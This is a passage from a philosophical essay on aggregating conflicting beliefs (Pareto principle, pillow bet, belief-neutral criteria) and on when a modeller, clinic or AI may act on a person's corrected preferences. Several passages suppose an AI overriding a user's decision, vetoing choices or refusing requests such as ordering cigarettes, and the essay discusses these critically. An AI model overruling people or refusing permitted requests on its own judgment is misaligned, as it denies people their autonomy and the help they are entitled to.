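Patients' corrected beliefs may still disagree even when a modeller predicts every patient's choices well. After one favourable report, the original Ana's probability is 0.07 and the wary Ana's is 0.60, though both have updated correctly. This disagreement does no harm while each woman decides about her own treatment. But a clinic, a town or a machine acting for everyone has to make one choice for both, and the modeller then has to estimate what they would want together.

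One could start by respecting whatever people agree on. Under what economists call the Pareto principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. This seems to avoid having to decide whose beliefs are right and should serve as the baseline. But the principle can go wrong, as a bet about a pillow shows.

### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, describe two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about a pillow's filling. Joe was 90% sure it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. They bet $100 on it, but could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and a new one would cost $50. In the version that Brunnermeier and colleagues presented in 2012, the two men share that cost.

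Joe expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55, and Bob's sum is the same. Both want the bet, so by the Pareto principle society should want it too. But the $100 only moves from one man to the other, and the pillow is ruined. Under any single belief about the filling, the pair loses $50:

| Chance that the filling is natural | Joe's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
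| 0.9 (Joe's belief) | 55 | −105 | −50 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −25 | −50 |
| 0.1 (Bob's belief) | −105 | 55 | −50 |

Perhaps they enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow, which someone could find out by asking them. But if each man agreed only because he expected to win, their agreement rests on beliefs that can't both be right.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a choice but have conflicting reasons for it. He imagines a small, poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to their rich neighbour. Some think the bridge will sweep away their old way of life and are eager for that. The others love that way of life and think the bridge will only make things a little more convenient. The two groups disagree about both what will happen and what would be good, and these disagreements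 cancel out. Mongin concludes that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge or to oppose it.

Mongin assumes that everyone is a perfect Bayesian and shows that spurious agreement is still easy to construct whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. He also separates what people prefer from what they are entitled to decide, so citizens who vote for the bridge may have a right to it. But a modeller estimating what people would want can't appeal to a vote that hasn't taken place.

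### Why averages conflict with unanimity

The Pareto principle requires society to respect unanimous preferences. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if people agree on the probabilities, and each person and society as a whole maximise expected utility, this principle requires society's utility to be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, that averaging people's beliefs as well as their utilities conflicts with the Pareto principle when both differ.

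A small gamble shows why. Someone offers Joe $1 if the filling is natural, but Joe must pay $2 if it is artificial. Bob gets ten cents either way, and this time nobody has to cut the pillow. Joe expects to gain 70 cents and Bob is sure of ten, so both accept. A modeller who averages their beliefs to 0.5 and adds up their gains gets −50 cents for Joe and 10 cents for Bob, a total of −40 cents, and rejects an offer they both want.

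To approve every offer of this sort, the modeller would have to value a dollar for Joe nine times as much when the filling is natural as when it is artificial, because Joe thinks natural is nine times as likely. Similar offers to Bob would require the opposite ratio for Bob's money. But the modeller has only one probability for "natural", so he has to use the same ratio for both men. He can satisfy the Pareto principle only by adopting one man's belief and giving the other man's gains no weight, which makes the first man a dictator.

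A more flexible account of what society prefers doesn't remove the difficulty. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar impossibility for a class of preferences more general than expected utility.

### Counting only agreement based on shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by weakening the Pareto principle. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their chances of winning can't both be that high, so society needn't favour the duel just because they both do.

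The weaker principle applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler prove that a society satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with the weights on probabilities adding up to one. The weaker principle therefore requires averaging. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) extends the result by showing that societies that only approximately satisfy such conditions have utilities and probabilities close to weighted sums.

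Joe and Bob disagree about the filling, so the restricted principle doesn't require anyone to approve their bet. A modeller who weights the two men equally rejects it because it loses $50 in total. But the theorem doesn't specify the weights. If he adopts Joe's belief and counts Joe's gains and losses three times as heavily as Bob's, the bet scores 3 × 55 − 105 = 60 and he approves it. Choosing how much each person's belief should count is also a choice of baseline.

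A Bayesian modeller can't keep the weights fixed as evidence comes in, either. Suppose he gives the original Ana and the wary Ana equal weight. Averaging their priors of 0.30 and 0.90 gives 0.60, which a favourable report lowers to 0.20, where taking the medicine and refusing it are equally good. If he instead updates each woman's belief first and then averages the results, 1/15 and 0.60, he gets 1/3, and refusing is clearly better. The two methods agree only if he gives the original Ana three times the wary Ana's weight after the report, because she had thought a favourable report three times as probable (0.675 against 0.225).

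Averages can also go wrong when people have private information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in secret and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. An observer asks each person how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them, meaning none or two. Both answer 10%, so a modeller who averages their answers also gets 10%. But a person gives that answer only if her own ball was white, because the total is then even only if the other person's ball was white too. (With a black ball she would say 90%.) So both balls were white, and the right answer is 100%.

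*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) uses this kind of case to argue against the restricted Pareto principle. The principle can require society to adopt a unanimous preference that everyone would give up after sharing what they know. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the principle would also know enough to pool their information, and should do that first. Likewise, if the wary Ana knows something about her mother's illness that the original Ana doesn't, a modeller should give both versions of her that evidence before averaging anything.

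### Two tests that leave the beliefs alone

Averaging produces one set of beliefs for the whole group. Two other proposals involve checking whether a choice would still be justified under many possible sets of beliefs, without settling on one.

Brunnermeier and colleagues call their test the belief-neutral criterion. They count as reasonable every weighted average of the parties' beliefs:

$$\Pi_h = h_1\Pi_1 + h_2\Pi_2 + \dots + h_n\Pi_n, \qquad h_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i h_i = 1.$$

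Here Πᵢ is person *i*'s belief and *hᵢ* is its weight. The planner takes each of these averages in turn and uses it to assess everyone's prospects. An option is belief-neutral superior to another if its expected total welfare is at least as high under every reasonable belief, and higher under at least one.

In the pillow bet, the reasonable beliefs give "natural" any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The pair loses $50 under each of them, so not betting is belief-neutral superior if a dollar counts equally for both men. Brunnermeier and colleagues also give a criterion that doesn't use welfare weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may differ from one belief to the next. Under Joe's belief, if Bob gave him $55 and they left the pillow intact, Joe would be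 as well off as with the bet and Bob would be $50 better off. A suitable payment between them exists for every other reasonable belief, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that keeps closer to what people actually prefer. A person is involved in a choice between two options if she cares which one she gets in at least one possible state of the world. One option then dominates another if it meets two conditions:

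1. Everyone involved strictly prefers it, judging by her own beliefs.
2. There is some single belief under which everyone involved would strictly prefer it.

Condition 2 allows a belief that nobody holds, even one outside the range of beliefs people do hold. The pillow bet meets condition 1 but fails condition 2, because no single belief gives both Joe and Bob a positive expected gain. If *q* is the chance that the filling is natural, Joe's expected gain is 200*q* − 125, which is positive only when *q* is above 0.625, and Bob's is 75 − 200*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below 0.375.

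Not betting doesn't dominate either, because neither man prefers it, so the two options are unranked under the no-betting criterion. The bet is worse only under the belief-neutral criterion, which sets aside what each man expects on his own beliefs. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that this is paternalistic. They intend the criterion for cases in which a planner already knows that somebody's beliefs are distorted, for example because people keep losing money on trades that no other motive explains.

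Both tests allow some deals between people whose beliefs differ. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose its $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he will put up the million for half the profit, which is worthwhile for him whenever the chance is above one in six. The deal passes both tests because it doesn't depend on their disagreement: both gain at any chance of success from 30% to 90%.

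Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, suggest a stricter rule, under which everyone must prefer an option whichever person's belief is used to judge it. Agnes and Barry's deal also passes this rule. This is the most reassuring kind of agreement for a modeller, because no party would have to change her mind about the deal if she came to share another's belief.

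### Agreeing because each side expects to win

These tests also apply to the agreement behind the Bayesian baseline. Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers and an atheist may both accept extrapolation because each side expects it to favour its own view. In a similar example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment and others oppose it, and each group believes more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Both groups support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

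Suppose each camp values its own view winning at 10, the other view winning at −20, and having no machine at 0. If each is 90% sure that its own view will win, each expects extrapolation to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. But the believers gain only if the chance that extrapolation favours Islam is above 2/3, and the atheists gain only if it is below 1/3. No shared belief would justify the plan for both camps, so their agreement is spurious in the same way as the pillow bet.

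The result changes if each camp wants the true view to win, whichever side holds it. Suppose everyone assigns a value of 10 to the true view winning and −20 to the false view winning. Anyone who thinks the procedure is more than two thirds likely to find the truth then wants to use the procedure, whatever she believes about God. The two physicists are in this position. Each would rather have the right figure for the electron's mass than their own, so a shared belief in the experiments is enough to justify their agreement.

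So a defender of Bayesian updating can appeal to prior agreement only among people who would rather be corrected than win. Some believers would, but a procedure that reliably finds the truth offers much less to the devout Ana if she values loyalty to her church whether or not there is a command.

### Adding a third person

Neither criterion requires deciding who is wrong about the pillow, but the modeller still has to choose whose beliefs and which possibilities to include. Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate this with a variant in which Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, so that destroying it would do some good. The bet then has a positive total under Bob's belief and a negative one under Joe's, so they can't rank it.

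Suppose instead that Joe and Bob keep their original beliefs and think the pillow can't contain poison, but a third person, Carol, is 90% sure it is full of poison. If she is right, destroying the pillow is worth $100 to each of the three, and Joe and Bob call off their bet but still share the cost of a new pillow.

The group still loses $50 under Joe's or Bob's belief, but it gains 0.9 × 300 − 50 = $220 under Carol's. If her belief has weight *h* in the average, the group's total is 270*h* − 50, which is positive when *h* is above about 0.19. The belief-neutral criterion is therefore inconclusive, because the group gains under some reasonable beliefs and loses under others.

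The no-betting criterion goes further and approves the bet. All three people want it given their own beliefs, and there is also a shared belief that would justify it for everyone. If they were all certain of poison, Joe and Bob would each gain 100 − 25 = $75 and Carol would gain $100.

Leaving Carol out restores the belief-neutral verdict, because no average of Joe's and Bob's beliefs gives poison any probability. It doesn't change the no-betting verdict as long as poison stays on the list of possibilities, since the shared belief needn't be anyone's:

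| Who and what the modeller includes | Belief-neutral criterion | No-betting criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Joe and Bob, with poison not on the list | Not betting is better | No verdict |
| Joe and Bob, with poison on the list | Not betting is better | The bet is better |
| Joe, Bob and Carol | No verdict | The bet is better |

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. An option could pass their test, they point out, if someone added a state in which it brought everyone eternal bliss, even if everyone concerned assigned that state zero probability. Economists can usually keep such states out of a model of the oil price. But in a dispute about religion, one side may think eternal bliss is what is at stake, and a modeller who excludes it has assumed from the start that this side is wrong.

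They allow beliefs that nobody holds because, once people disagree, at least one person is wrong, and it is hard to rule out that everyone is. The belief-neutral criterion has trouble when everyone is wrong. Suppose everyone in a village puts the medicine's chance of harm between 0.60 and 0.90, and each villager has the original Ana's utilities. Refusing is better for everyone under every average of their beliefs, so refusal is belief-neutral superior, even if a doctor in the next town has a hundred favourable trials. If the modeller adds the doctor's belief, refusal is no longer belief-neutral superior.

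Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner to add beliefs to the set when he knows the truth may lie outside it, and to remove beliefs he knows are wrong. This is sensible, and it would let him remove Carol's belief if he had tested the pillow for poison. But if he removes the devout Ana's belief in God's command because he is sure it is false, he has chosen a baseline after all, and the criterion is neutral only among the beliefs he includes.

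### Later versions and a reply

Later work has refined how to choose the set. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* restricts unanimity to beliefs that society can consider reasonable, and again averages beliefs and tastes separately. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) lets society keep a set of probabilities instead of one, as long as each is a weighted average of individual beliefs, so the range of society's probabilities is never wider than the range of its members' beliefs.

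People may also be unsure of their own probabilities, and spurious agreement can arise even when they are all unsure in the same way. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians who both put the chance of some event between 0.2 and 0.8. A reform would give one of them 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and the other the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. Neither politician will judge the status quo at least as good as the reform, because the range includes probabilities at which the reform is better for her. But those probabilities are above 0.7 for one politician and below 0.3 for the other, and under the reform they lose 40 between them whatever happens.

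Kurata and Nakamura therefore count agreement only where people rank the relevant outcomes in the same way. In those cases, they also count shared doubt. Suppose both politicians would gain 30 if the event happens and lose 70 if it doesn't, so the reform is worthwhile only if the chance is at least 0.7. One puts the chance between 0.6 and 0.8, the other puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, and neither would endorse the reform. An earlier rule would have let society adopt 0.8 as its only probability and go ahead. Under Kurata and Nakamura's rule, for every pair of probabilities made up of one from each politician's range, society must keep at least one weighted average of the two. For 0.6 and 0.3, any such average is below 0.7, so society can't endorse the reform. They study the same idea for choices with known probabilities in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026).

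This protects people who aren't sure, whom a modeller might otherwise ignore. It also makes society slower to reach any verdict, and one person with a very wide range of probabilities can block many verdicts.

*Regulation based on differences in beliefs* challenges attempts to restrict trades that depend on disagreement. It proposes three conditions for a consistent regulator. He shouldn't object to a trade between people with identical beliefs. If he accepts several unrelated trades of that kind separately, he should also accept them together. And if he accepts two unrelated trades together, he should accept either one alone. Only a policy of allowing every trade meets all three conditions. Anyone who wants to stop the pillow bet has to reject at least one of them, and none is obviously unreasonable. This is less of a problem for a modeller who only declines to count the bet as evidence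 of what Joe and Bob would want, since he isn't stopping anyone from making it.

### Why the tests seldom help with one person

These tests offer little help to a modeller who wants to avoid choosing a baseline for Ana alone. Brunnermeier and colleagues say their criterion doesn't apply to an individual's mistake about nature, because nature has no welfare to include in the total. An observer can tell that Joe and Bob are worse off as a pair because when Joe wins, Bob loses, but if Ana wrongly refuses a safe medicine, nobody gains on the other side of the bet.

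The modeller could consider his own belief alongside hers. If the wary Ana is at 0.60 after the report and he is at 1/15, some weighted averages of their beliefs fall above 0.20 and others below it. Her best choice changes at 0.20, so he can't tell which choice is best for her. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner in this case to leave things as they are.

One useful exception arises when people agree on how common a risk is but each thinks it will fall on somebody else. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of motorists who know the average accident rate but don't wear seat belts because they expect other drivers to have the accidents. Suppose 100 drivers agree that five of them will crash this year, but each puts his own chance at 1%. Wearing a belt causes a driver discomfort worth 2 and prevents harm worth 100 in a crash, so each declines to wear one. Yet every driver also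 believes that if they all wore belts, the group would avoid harm worth 500 in exchange for discomfort worth 200. A rule requiring belts is therefore belief-neutral superior to having no rule. The modeller has used only figures that the drivers accept, and each driver can still believe that he didn't need a belt himself.

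## Acting on a corrected preference

The seat-belt figures show that drivers would do better under a rule, by their own reckoning, but fining a driver who ignores it needs a separate justification, such as the state's authority over its roads. Acting on a model of what Ana would want also needs a separate justification. Even if the modeller is right that she would want the medicine if she had read the report, it would be wrong for him to dissolve it in her tea.

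Yudkowsky lists six things a helper could do when Fred asks for box A but the diamond is in box B. The helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him box B. He could also destroy box A, quietly move the diamond into it, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. Fred's corrected preference is for box B in every case, but the responses differ in whether they leave the decision to him.

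### Five uses of the same result

A modeller who has worked out what Ana would want can use the result in at least five ways, listed from least to most intrusive.

| Use | In Ana's case | What the modeller has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her the fact | Say that about one in fifteen such medicines is harmful | The figure |
| Offer the evidence | Show her the report and answer her doubts | The figure, and a fair choice of what to show |
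| Change the default | Give the medicine to every patient who doesn't opt out | What most patients would want, and who would fail to opt out |
| Decline her request | Refuse to drive her to a healer who sells a useless syrup | That the request would defeat her own aim, unless he has reasons of his own to refuse |
| Act against her decision | Treat her although she has refused | Her beliefs and wants in particular, and an authority that no model can supply |

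Telling Ana a fact hardly requires an idealised preference model. If the modeller has mistaken the reluctant Ana for the worried one, she will listen, agree and still refuse. Offering the evidence also lets the distrustful Ana apply her own likelihood ratio, stop at 0.25 and explain why. But the experiments with AI dialogues showed that a skilled persuader can strengthen false beliefs about as well as weaken them, so the modeller needs a way of choosing evidence that would also expose his own mistakes.

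Defaults affect people who never discuss the matter with anyone. The original Ana, with her belief corrected, gains about 13.3 by taking the medicine instead of refusing it. The devout Ana loses about 455 by her own beliefs. If their utilities are comparable, a clinic that treated everyone without asking would do more harm than good once about 3% of its patients were like the devout Ana. If nine in ten of those patients noticed the default and opted out, the limit would rise to about 23%. Both limits depend on using the devout patients' own beliefs. If the clinic replaced their 95% with the atheist modeller's 0.1%, each of them would appear to gain 12.8, and the clinic would see no reason to make opting out easy.

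Declining a request doesn't always depend on what the person would want. Yudkowsky says that he wouldn't help Fred murder Steve whatever Fred's extrapolated wishes were, because a private citizen needn't help in ways that conflict with his own ethics. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives a more ordinary case, a smoker who wrongly thinks that cigarettes hardly affect his health. An AI assistant could tell him the risks and still order the cigarettes. If it refused, he could buy them at a shop, but its refusal would amount to a ban if the same system handled everything he bought.

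Overruling Ana's decision can leave her worse off by her own standards even if the model is accurate. Being overruled is unpleasant, and she may value making her own decisions. If being forced reduces the value of treatment to her by more than 13.3, she ends up worse off than she would be without treatment.

### Distance, disagreement and the veto

Yudkowsky sets his own limits using a measure he calls distance, which reflects how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated want to the actual person and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the want. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, they would find the want incomprehensible, which is worse than outrageous.

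The original Ana is close to wanting the medicine, since she only has to read the report. The distrustful Ana might want it after a year of studying how trials work. How close the devout Ana is depends on whether she would ever come to doubt the command, which is disputed.

Yudkowsky allows humans to extrapolate one another's wishes only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thinks people are too bad at this to go further, and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good, though he accepts that parents and children are an exception. By this rule, a friend who has made his case to the distrustful Ana should accept her refusal.

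Yudkowsky doesn't extend the rule to a very powerful machine. Suppose a genie tries to warn Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred orders it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting that wish and shooting Fred. A machine may therefore extrapolate further than a friend may, but he wants distant extrapolations to count more as a veto than as a command. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes they have. When people's wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, an early version of the machine should leave the problem for a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

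Later in the same essay, he worries that if every change needs broad agreement, people will be unable to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He therefore demotes the rules about influence to features of a society that people might choose to live in, and leaves open whether the machine should start with them.

These limits answer part of the objection that the standard isn't neutral. A short-distance correction has neutrality of justification because the person's own agreement supports it, and believers and atheists can use the test against each other equally easily. The friend's rule also applies equally to both, since the devout Ana can stop an atheist from acting on his model of her, and he can stop her church from acting on its model of him.

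The "obvious in retrospect" test is much weaker at medium distance. People who lose a faith and people who find one may both say that the truth now seems obvious, so we can't use the test to tell which of them has been corrected. Yudkowsky also thinks the machine would hurt people by arguing with them, or even by displaying its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. That worry is reasonable, but we can't find out whether the devout Ana would have agreed with the result unless someone explains it to her.

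A veto isn't neutral either when there are few options. Ana can take the medicine or refuse it, so a machine that vetoes her refusal in effect orders her to take it. Yudkowsky has in mind vetoes that rule out only a small share of possible futures, which leave people more freedom. But which futures are ruled out still depends on whose model the machine uses. With an atheist's model, it might veto a childhood spent in a strict religious school, and with a believer's, one spent without any religion.

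He holds friends to a stricter rule than machines because friends are unreliable judges. A machine would qualify for the exemption only if researchers showed that it was more reliable. They could check this for medicines but not for the existence of God, so on that question a machine is no more justified than a friend in overriding the devout Ana's considered disagreement. When a belief is this contested, the limits reduce the harm a biased model can do but don't remove the bias.

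### Controlling what people hear

Even someone who only offers evidence has to decide what to leave out. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term epistemic paternalism for controlling what people hear in order to improve what they believe. His main example is the courtroom, where a judge may withhold a defendant's past crimes because jurors would give them too much weight. Schools similarly don't invite flat-earthers to teach geography. Goldman argued that such control is sometimes justified.

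Suppose Ana has read the trial report and puts the chance of harm at 1/15 when the clinic hears her aunt's story about the sick neighbour. The clinic thinks the story deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the chance to 1/8. It expects Ana to give the story a ratio of 5, which would raise her estimate to 0.26 and lead her to refuse the medicine. If the clinic doesn't tell her the story, she stays at 1/15, which is closer to 1/8 than 0.26 is, and takes the medicine, as she would if she had weighed the story the clinic's way. This reasoning depends on the clinic being right about the ratio, and Ana never gets the chance to dispute it.

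Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends the practice in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that people can't be relied on to correct their own biases, because they tend to think they are less biased than others. He would allow interference only if it fits with our other reasons, including moral ones, and if the evidence makes it highly likely that everyone affected will end up with better beliefs. Hiding the aunt's story fails this test if even one patient would have given it a ratio of 2, because the clinic's silence would leave her at 1/15 instead of 1/8.

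In a 2018 article, Emma Bullock criticises epistemic paternalism by posing a dilemma. If better beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification. If they matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that would justify interfering with someone's inquiries. A modeller who corrects Ana's belief to help her get what she wants is acting for the first reason, so he can't avoid the general question of when it is right to overrule people for their own good.

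Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij also need a way to tell when a belief has improved. The clinic could check how often reports like the aunt's turn out to be true, but no one can measure improvement in the devout Ana's belief without first assuming an answer about the command.

### False beliefs and the right to refuse

Doctors have to decide when a patient should lose her right to refuse treatment because of a mistaken belief. Medical ethicists usually think a refusal binds doctors if the patient is autonomous, meaning that she decides intentionally, with adequate understanding and free from controlling influences. In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) warns that if the standard for autonomy is too demanding, doctors will overrule people whose decisions deserve respect, and if it is too lax, they will defer to harmful decisions that aren't autonomous.

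Pugh's solution is that only some beliefs are "decisionally necessary", and others may be false without undermining the decision. A man who agrees to a vasectomy without realising that it will make him infertile hasn't made an autonomous decision, because he can't connect the operation with what he values. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* uses the same example and adds that the man needn't know how the body produces sperm. He can also learn the essential fact from other people, such as men who have had the operation.

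By this test the original Ana's refusal is probably autonomous. She knows what the medicine is for and that it might harm her, and her 0.30 was a reasonable estimate before the trial. Her doctor should show her the report, but he can't treat her as incompetent just because she hasn't seen it.

The distrustful Ana has read the report and doesn't accept its error rates. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses a distinction that fits her case. A patient *has been informed* of something if someone has told her and she understands it, but she *is informed* only if she also believes it. A doctor generally fulfils his duty to disclose once the patient understands. The paper allows that some facts, such as the risks of a clinical trial, may matter so much that the doctor must also try to correct a firmly held false belief.

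People disagree about how much understanding to require. *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care* describes a thin view, on which a patient need only grasp particular statements and statistics. Pugh borrows a case from the philosopher Rebecca Walker in which Maureen, who has HIV, refuses medication that she knows would greatly improve her chances of survival. She reasons that either she will die within ten years or she won't, so the statistics are irrelevant to her. Pugh denies that her decision is autonomous because she can't apply what she knows to her own life, an ability the thin view doesn't require.

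*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes a patient with early cervical cancer who refuses an operation that would almost certainly cure her. She does not believe she has cancer, because she feels well and thinks that people with cancer feel ill, and she is too prejudiced to trust her doctor, who is black. Her likelihood ratio for his diagnosis is close to 1, as the distrustful Ana's is for the trial. Ana's suspicion of manufacturers could be right, but the colour of a doctor's skin is no evidence about his diagnosis. To distinguish the two cases, a modeller has to judge the patient's reasons as well as her consistency.

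In 2023, an English judge ruled that Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a young woman with a rare disease, lacked the capacity to decide about her care. She didn't believe doctors who told her that she was dying, and wanted to try experimental treatment abroad. The Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in 2024, after her death. *Wish to die trying to live* argues that courts should distinguish someone who is incapable of believing a fact, perhaps because of a severe delusion, from someone who could believe it but chooses not to. A vaccine sceptic who disbelieves every health professional can still decide whether to have a vaccine.

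This protects unpopular beliefs, but the distrustful Ana fits neither description. She reached 0.25 by updating on the report with her own estimate of how honest trials are, not by choosing it, and she would move further if she learned that manufacturers had published everything. It seems more useful to ask whether a person would change her mind in response to evidence that she herself would accept.

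In *Updating our selves*, Niker, Reiner and Felsen (2015) treat a similar capacity as part of autonomy. Their example is Pat, a seventy-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. He can see that his son's children are thriving although their parents never married, yet he doesn't reconsider. His values are consistent and nobody has manipulated him, but on this account he is not autonomous with respect to that belief, because nothing he experiences can affect it. Reconsidering the belief could also lead him to reaffirm it.

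The requirement is mild for Pat, who believes his own eyes, but more serious for the islander, who holds that the elders' word outranks any observation. If a modeller calls the islander less than autonomous for ignoring observations, he loses his say over his own decisions as well as his beliefs because of the Bayesian baseline. Niker and colleagues present their account as a description of how autonomy works, and using it to justify overruling anyone would require a further argument.

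Pugh's hardest religious case closely resembles the devout Ana's. Jack, a Jehovah's Witness, is bleeding heavily after a car accident and refuses a transfusion because he thinks accepting blood would keep him out of the afterlife. If that were true, he would have an overwhelming reason to refuse. The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that such beliefs are irrational, because they don't respond to evidence and rest on an inconsistent reading of scripture. Adrienne Martin argues that ordinary medical practice has to assume they are false, but none of the three would treat Jack by force.

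Pugh replies that faith needn't be an ordinary belief. Someone can commit himself to an article of faith for the sake of a religious life he values, much as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast. Jack's refusal can then be autonomous, provided he recognises that the evidence doesn't support the article and has a practical reason for keeping it. This account suits a believer who would describe her own faith that way, but the devout Ana wouldn't, because she thinks the command is 95% probable and counts her experiences in prayer as evidence. To qualify, she would have to concede that the evidence doesn't support her belief, which she denies. Otherwise she must show that her belief is rational, and someone has to choose the standard for judging whether it is.

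English law partly avoids the problem. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to decide. A court can therefore uphold Jack's refusal without ruling on his theology, which is a practical advantage. Pugh finds the requirement hard to justify on grounds of autonomy, since the cause of an inability shouldn't matter if the person can't decide either way.

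Even a finding that Ana lacks capacity wouldn't settle what to do. Pugh points out that forced treatment can be harrowing and may do little good, and that people may have claims against interference with their bodies whether or not they are autonomous.

### Rules for AI systems

*Constructive Alignment* expresses its ban on making people's beliefs less accurate, which it calls the epistemic integrity constraint, as a formula:

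$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1}^{(j)})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t^{(j)}) \quad \text{for every } b^{(j)} \in \mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}.$$

Here $b_t^{(j)}$ is one of the person's beliefs now, and $b_{t+1}^{(j)}$ is the same belief one step later. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the belief's error, $\mathbb{E}$ takes the expected value, and $\mathcal{B}_{\text{up}}$ is the set of beliefs that influence what the person wants. An assistant that leaves Ana at 0.30 satisfies the rule, which requires only that her beliefs get no worse. The paper adds that a system may also help reduce errors where reliable evidence exists.

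If a system applies the rule one message at a time, the rule can stop it from sharing accurate and relevant evidence. Suppose the evidential standard includes both the trial report and the aunt's story, which has a ratio of 5, so that the correct chance of harm is 0.26. Ana has heard neither and is at 0.30. If the assistant shows her only the report, she moves to 0.07, which is further from 0.26 than 0.30 was. The rule forbids this but allows the assistant to give her both at once. This is a useful safeguard against selective disclosure, but it means the system has to know the right answer before it can share a piece of evidence.

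The paper leaves open which evidential standard to use. It limits the rule to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advises caution where reliable evidence is scarce. Whether God has forbidden blood is a factual question with moral consequences, so the first limit doesn't exclude it. If the standard puts the probability that God gave this command at 0.1%, an assistant may violate the rule by helping Ana, who is devout, find passages that support her church's teaching. If her church sets the standard, the assistant may instead violate the rule by casting doubt on those passages. Ana's protection therefore comes from the advice to be cautious, which isn't part of the formula.

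Another of the paper's constraints also gives Ana some protection. It limits how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a reference policy such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Talking Ana out of her faith would change a great many of her wants, so a system might have to stop even if the evidential standard favoured the change. The paper presents its constraints as one possible set, based on normative choices.

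Companies that build AI assistants publish rules for how they should behave, and revise those rules often. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tell the assistant to point out when an instruction or assumption seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect her decision, though it needn't keep helping if the result would be harmful. They also tell it not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only herself, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over her welfare. It should offer balanced information on contested questions, but where the evidence is clear it should say so plainly, even if that is unwelcome.

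Under either set of rules, an assistant should tell Ana what the trial found and leave the decision to her. Both companies rely mainly on the milder uses of a corrected preference and on declining some requests, so their assistants seldom need a full model of what a user would want. But someone still has to separate questions with clear evidence from those that people reasonably dispute, which is also a problem for Rawls's public reason. The rules describe only what a company intends, so anyone judging an assistant also has to look at its answers.

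### Judging a finished model

Someone who has to judge a finished model can ask about each choice its designers made.

1. What standard corrects the beliefs, and could its designers defend it to the people whose beliefs it changes?
2. How did they separate beliefs from wants? If they relied on choices alone, they may have confused the worried Ana with the reluctant one, or with the breadwinner.
3. Over what range of priors and likelihood ratios does the verdict hold, and who chose the evidence and the list of hypotheses?
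4. Does the verdict require replacing a religious or moral belief? If so, did anyone ask the person what she would want if she were wrong, and look for an option that is good either way?
5. Does the answer change if wants that depend on the belief, like Ana's 15 points of solidarity, disappear or grow?
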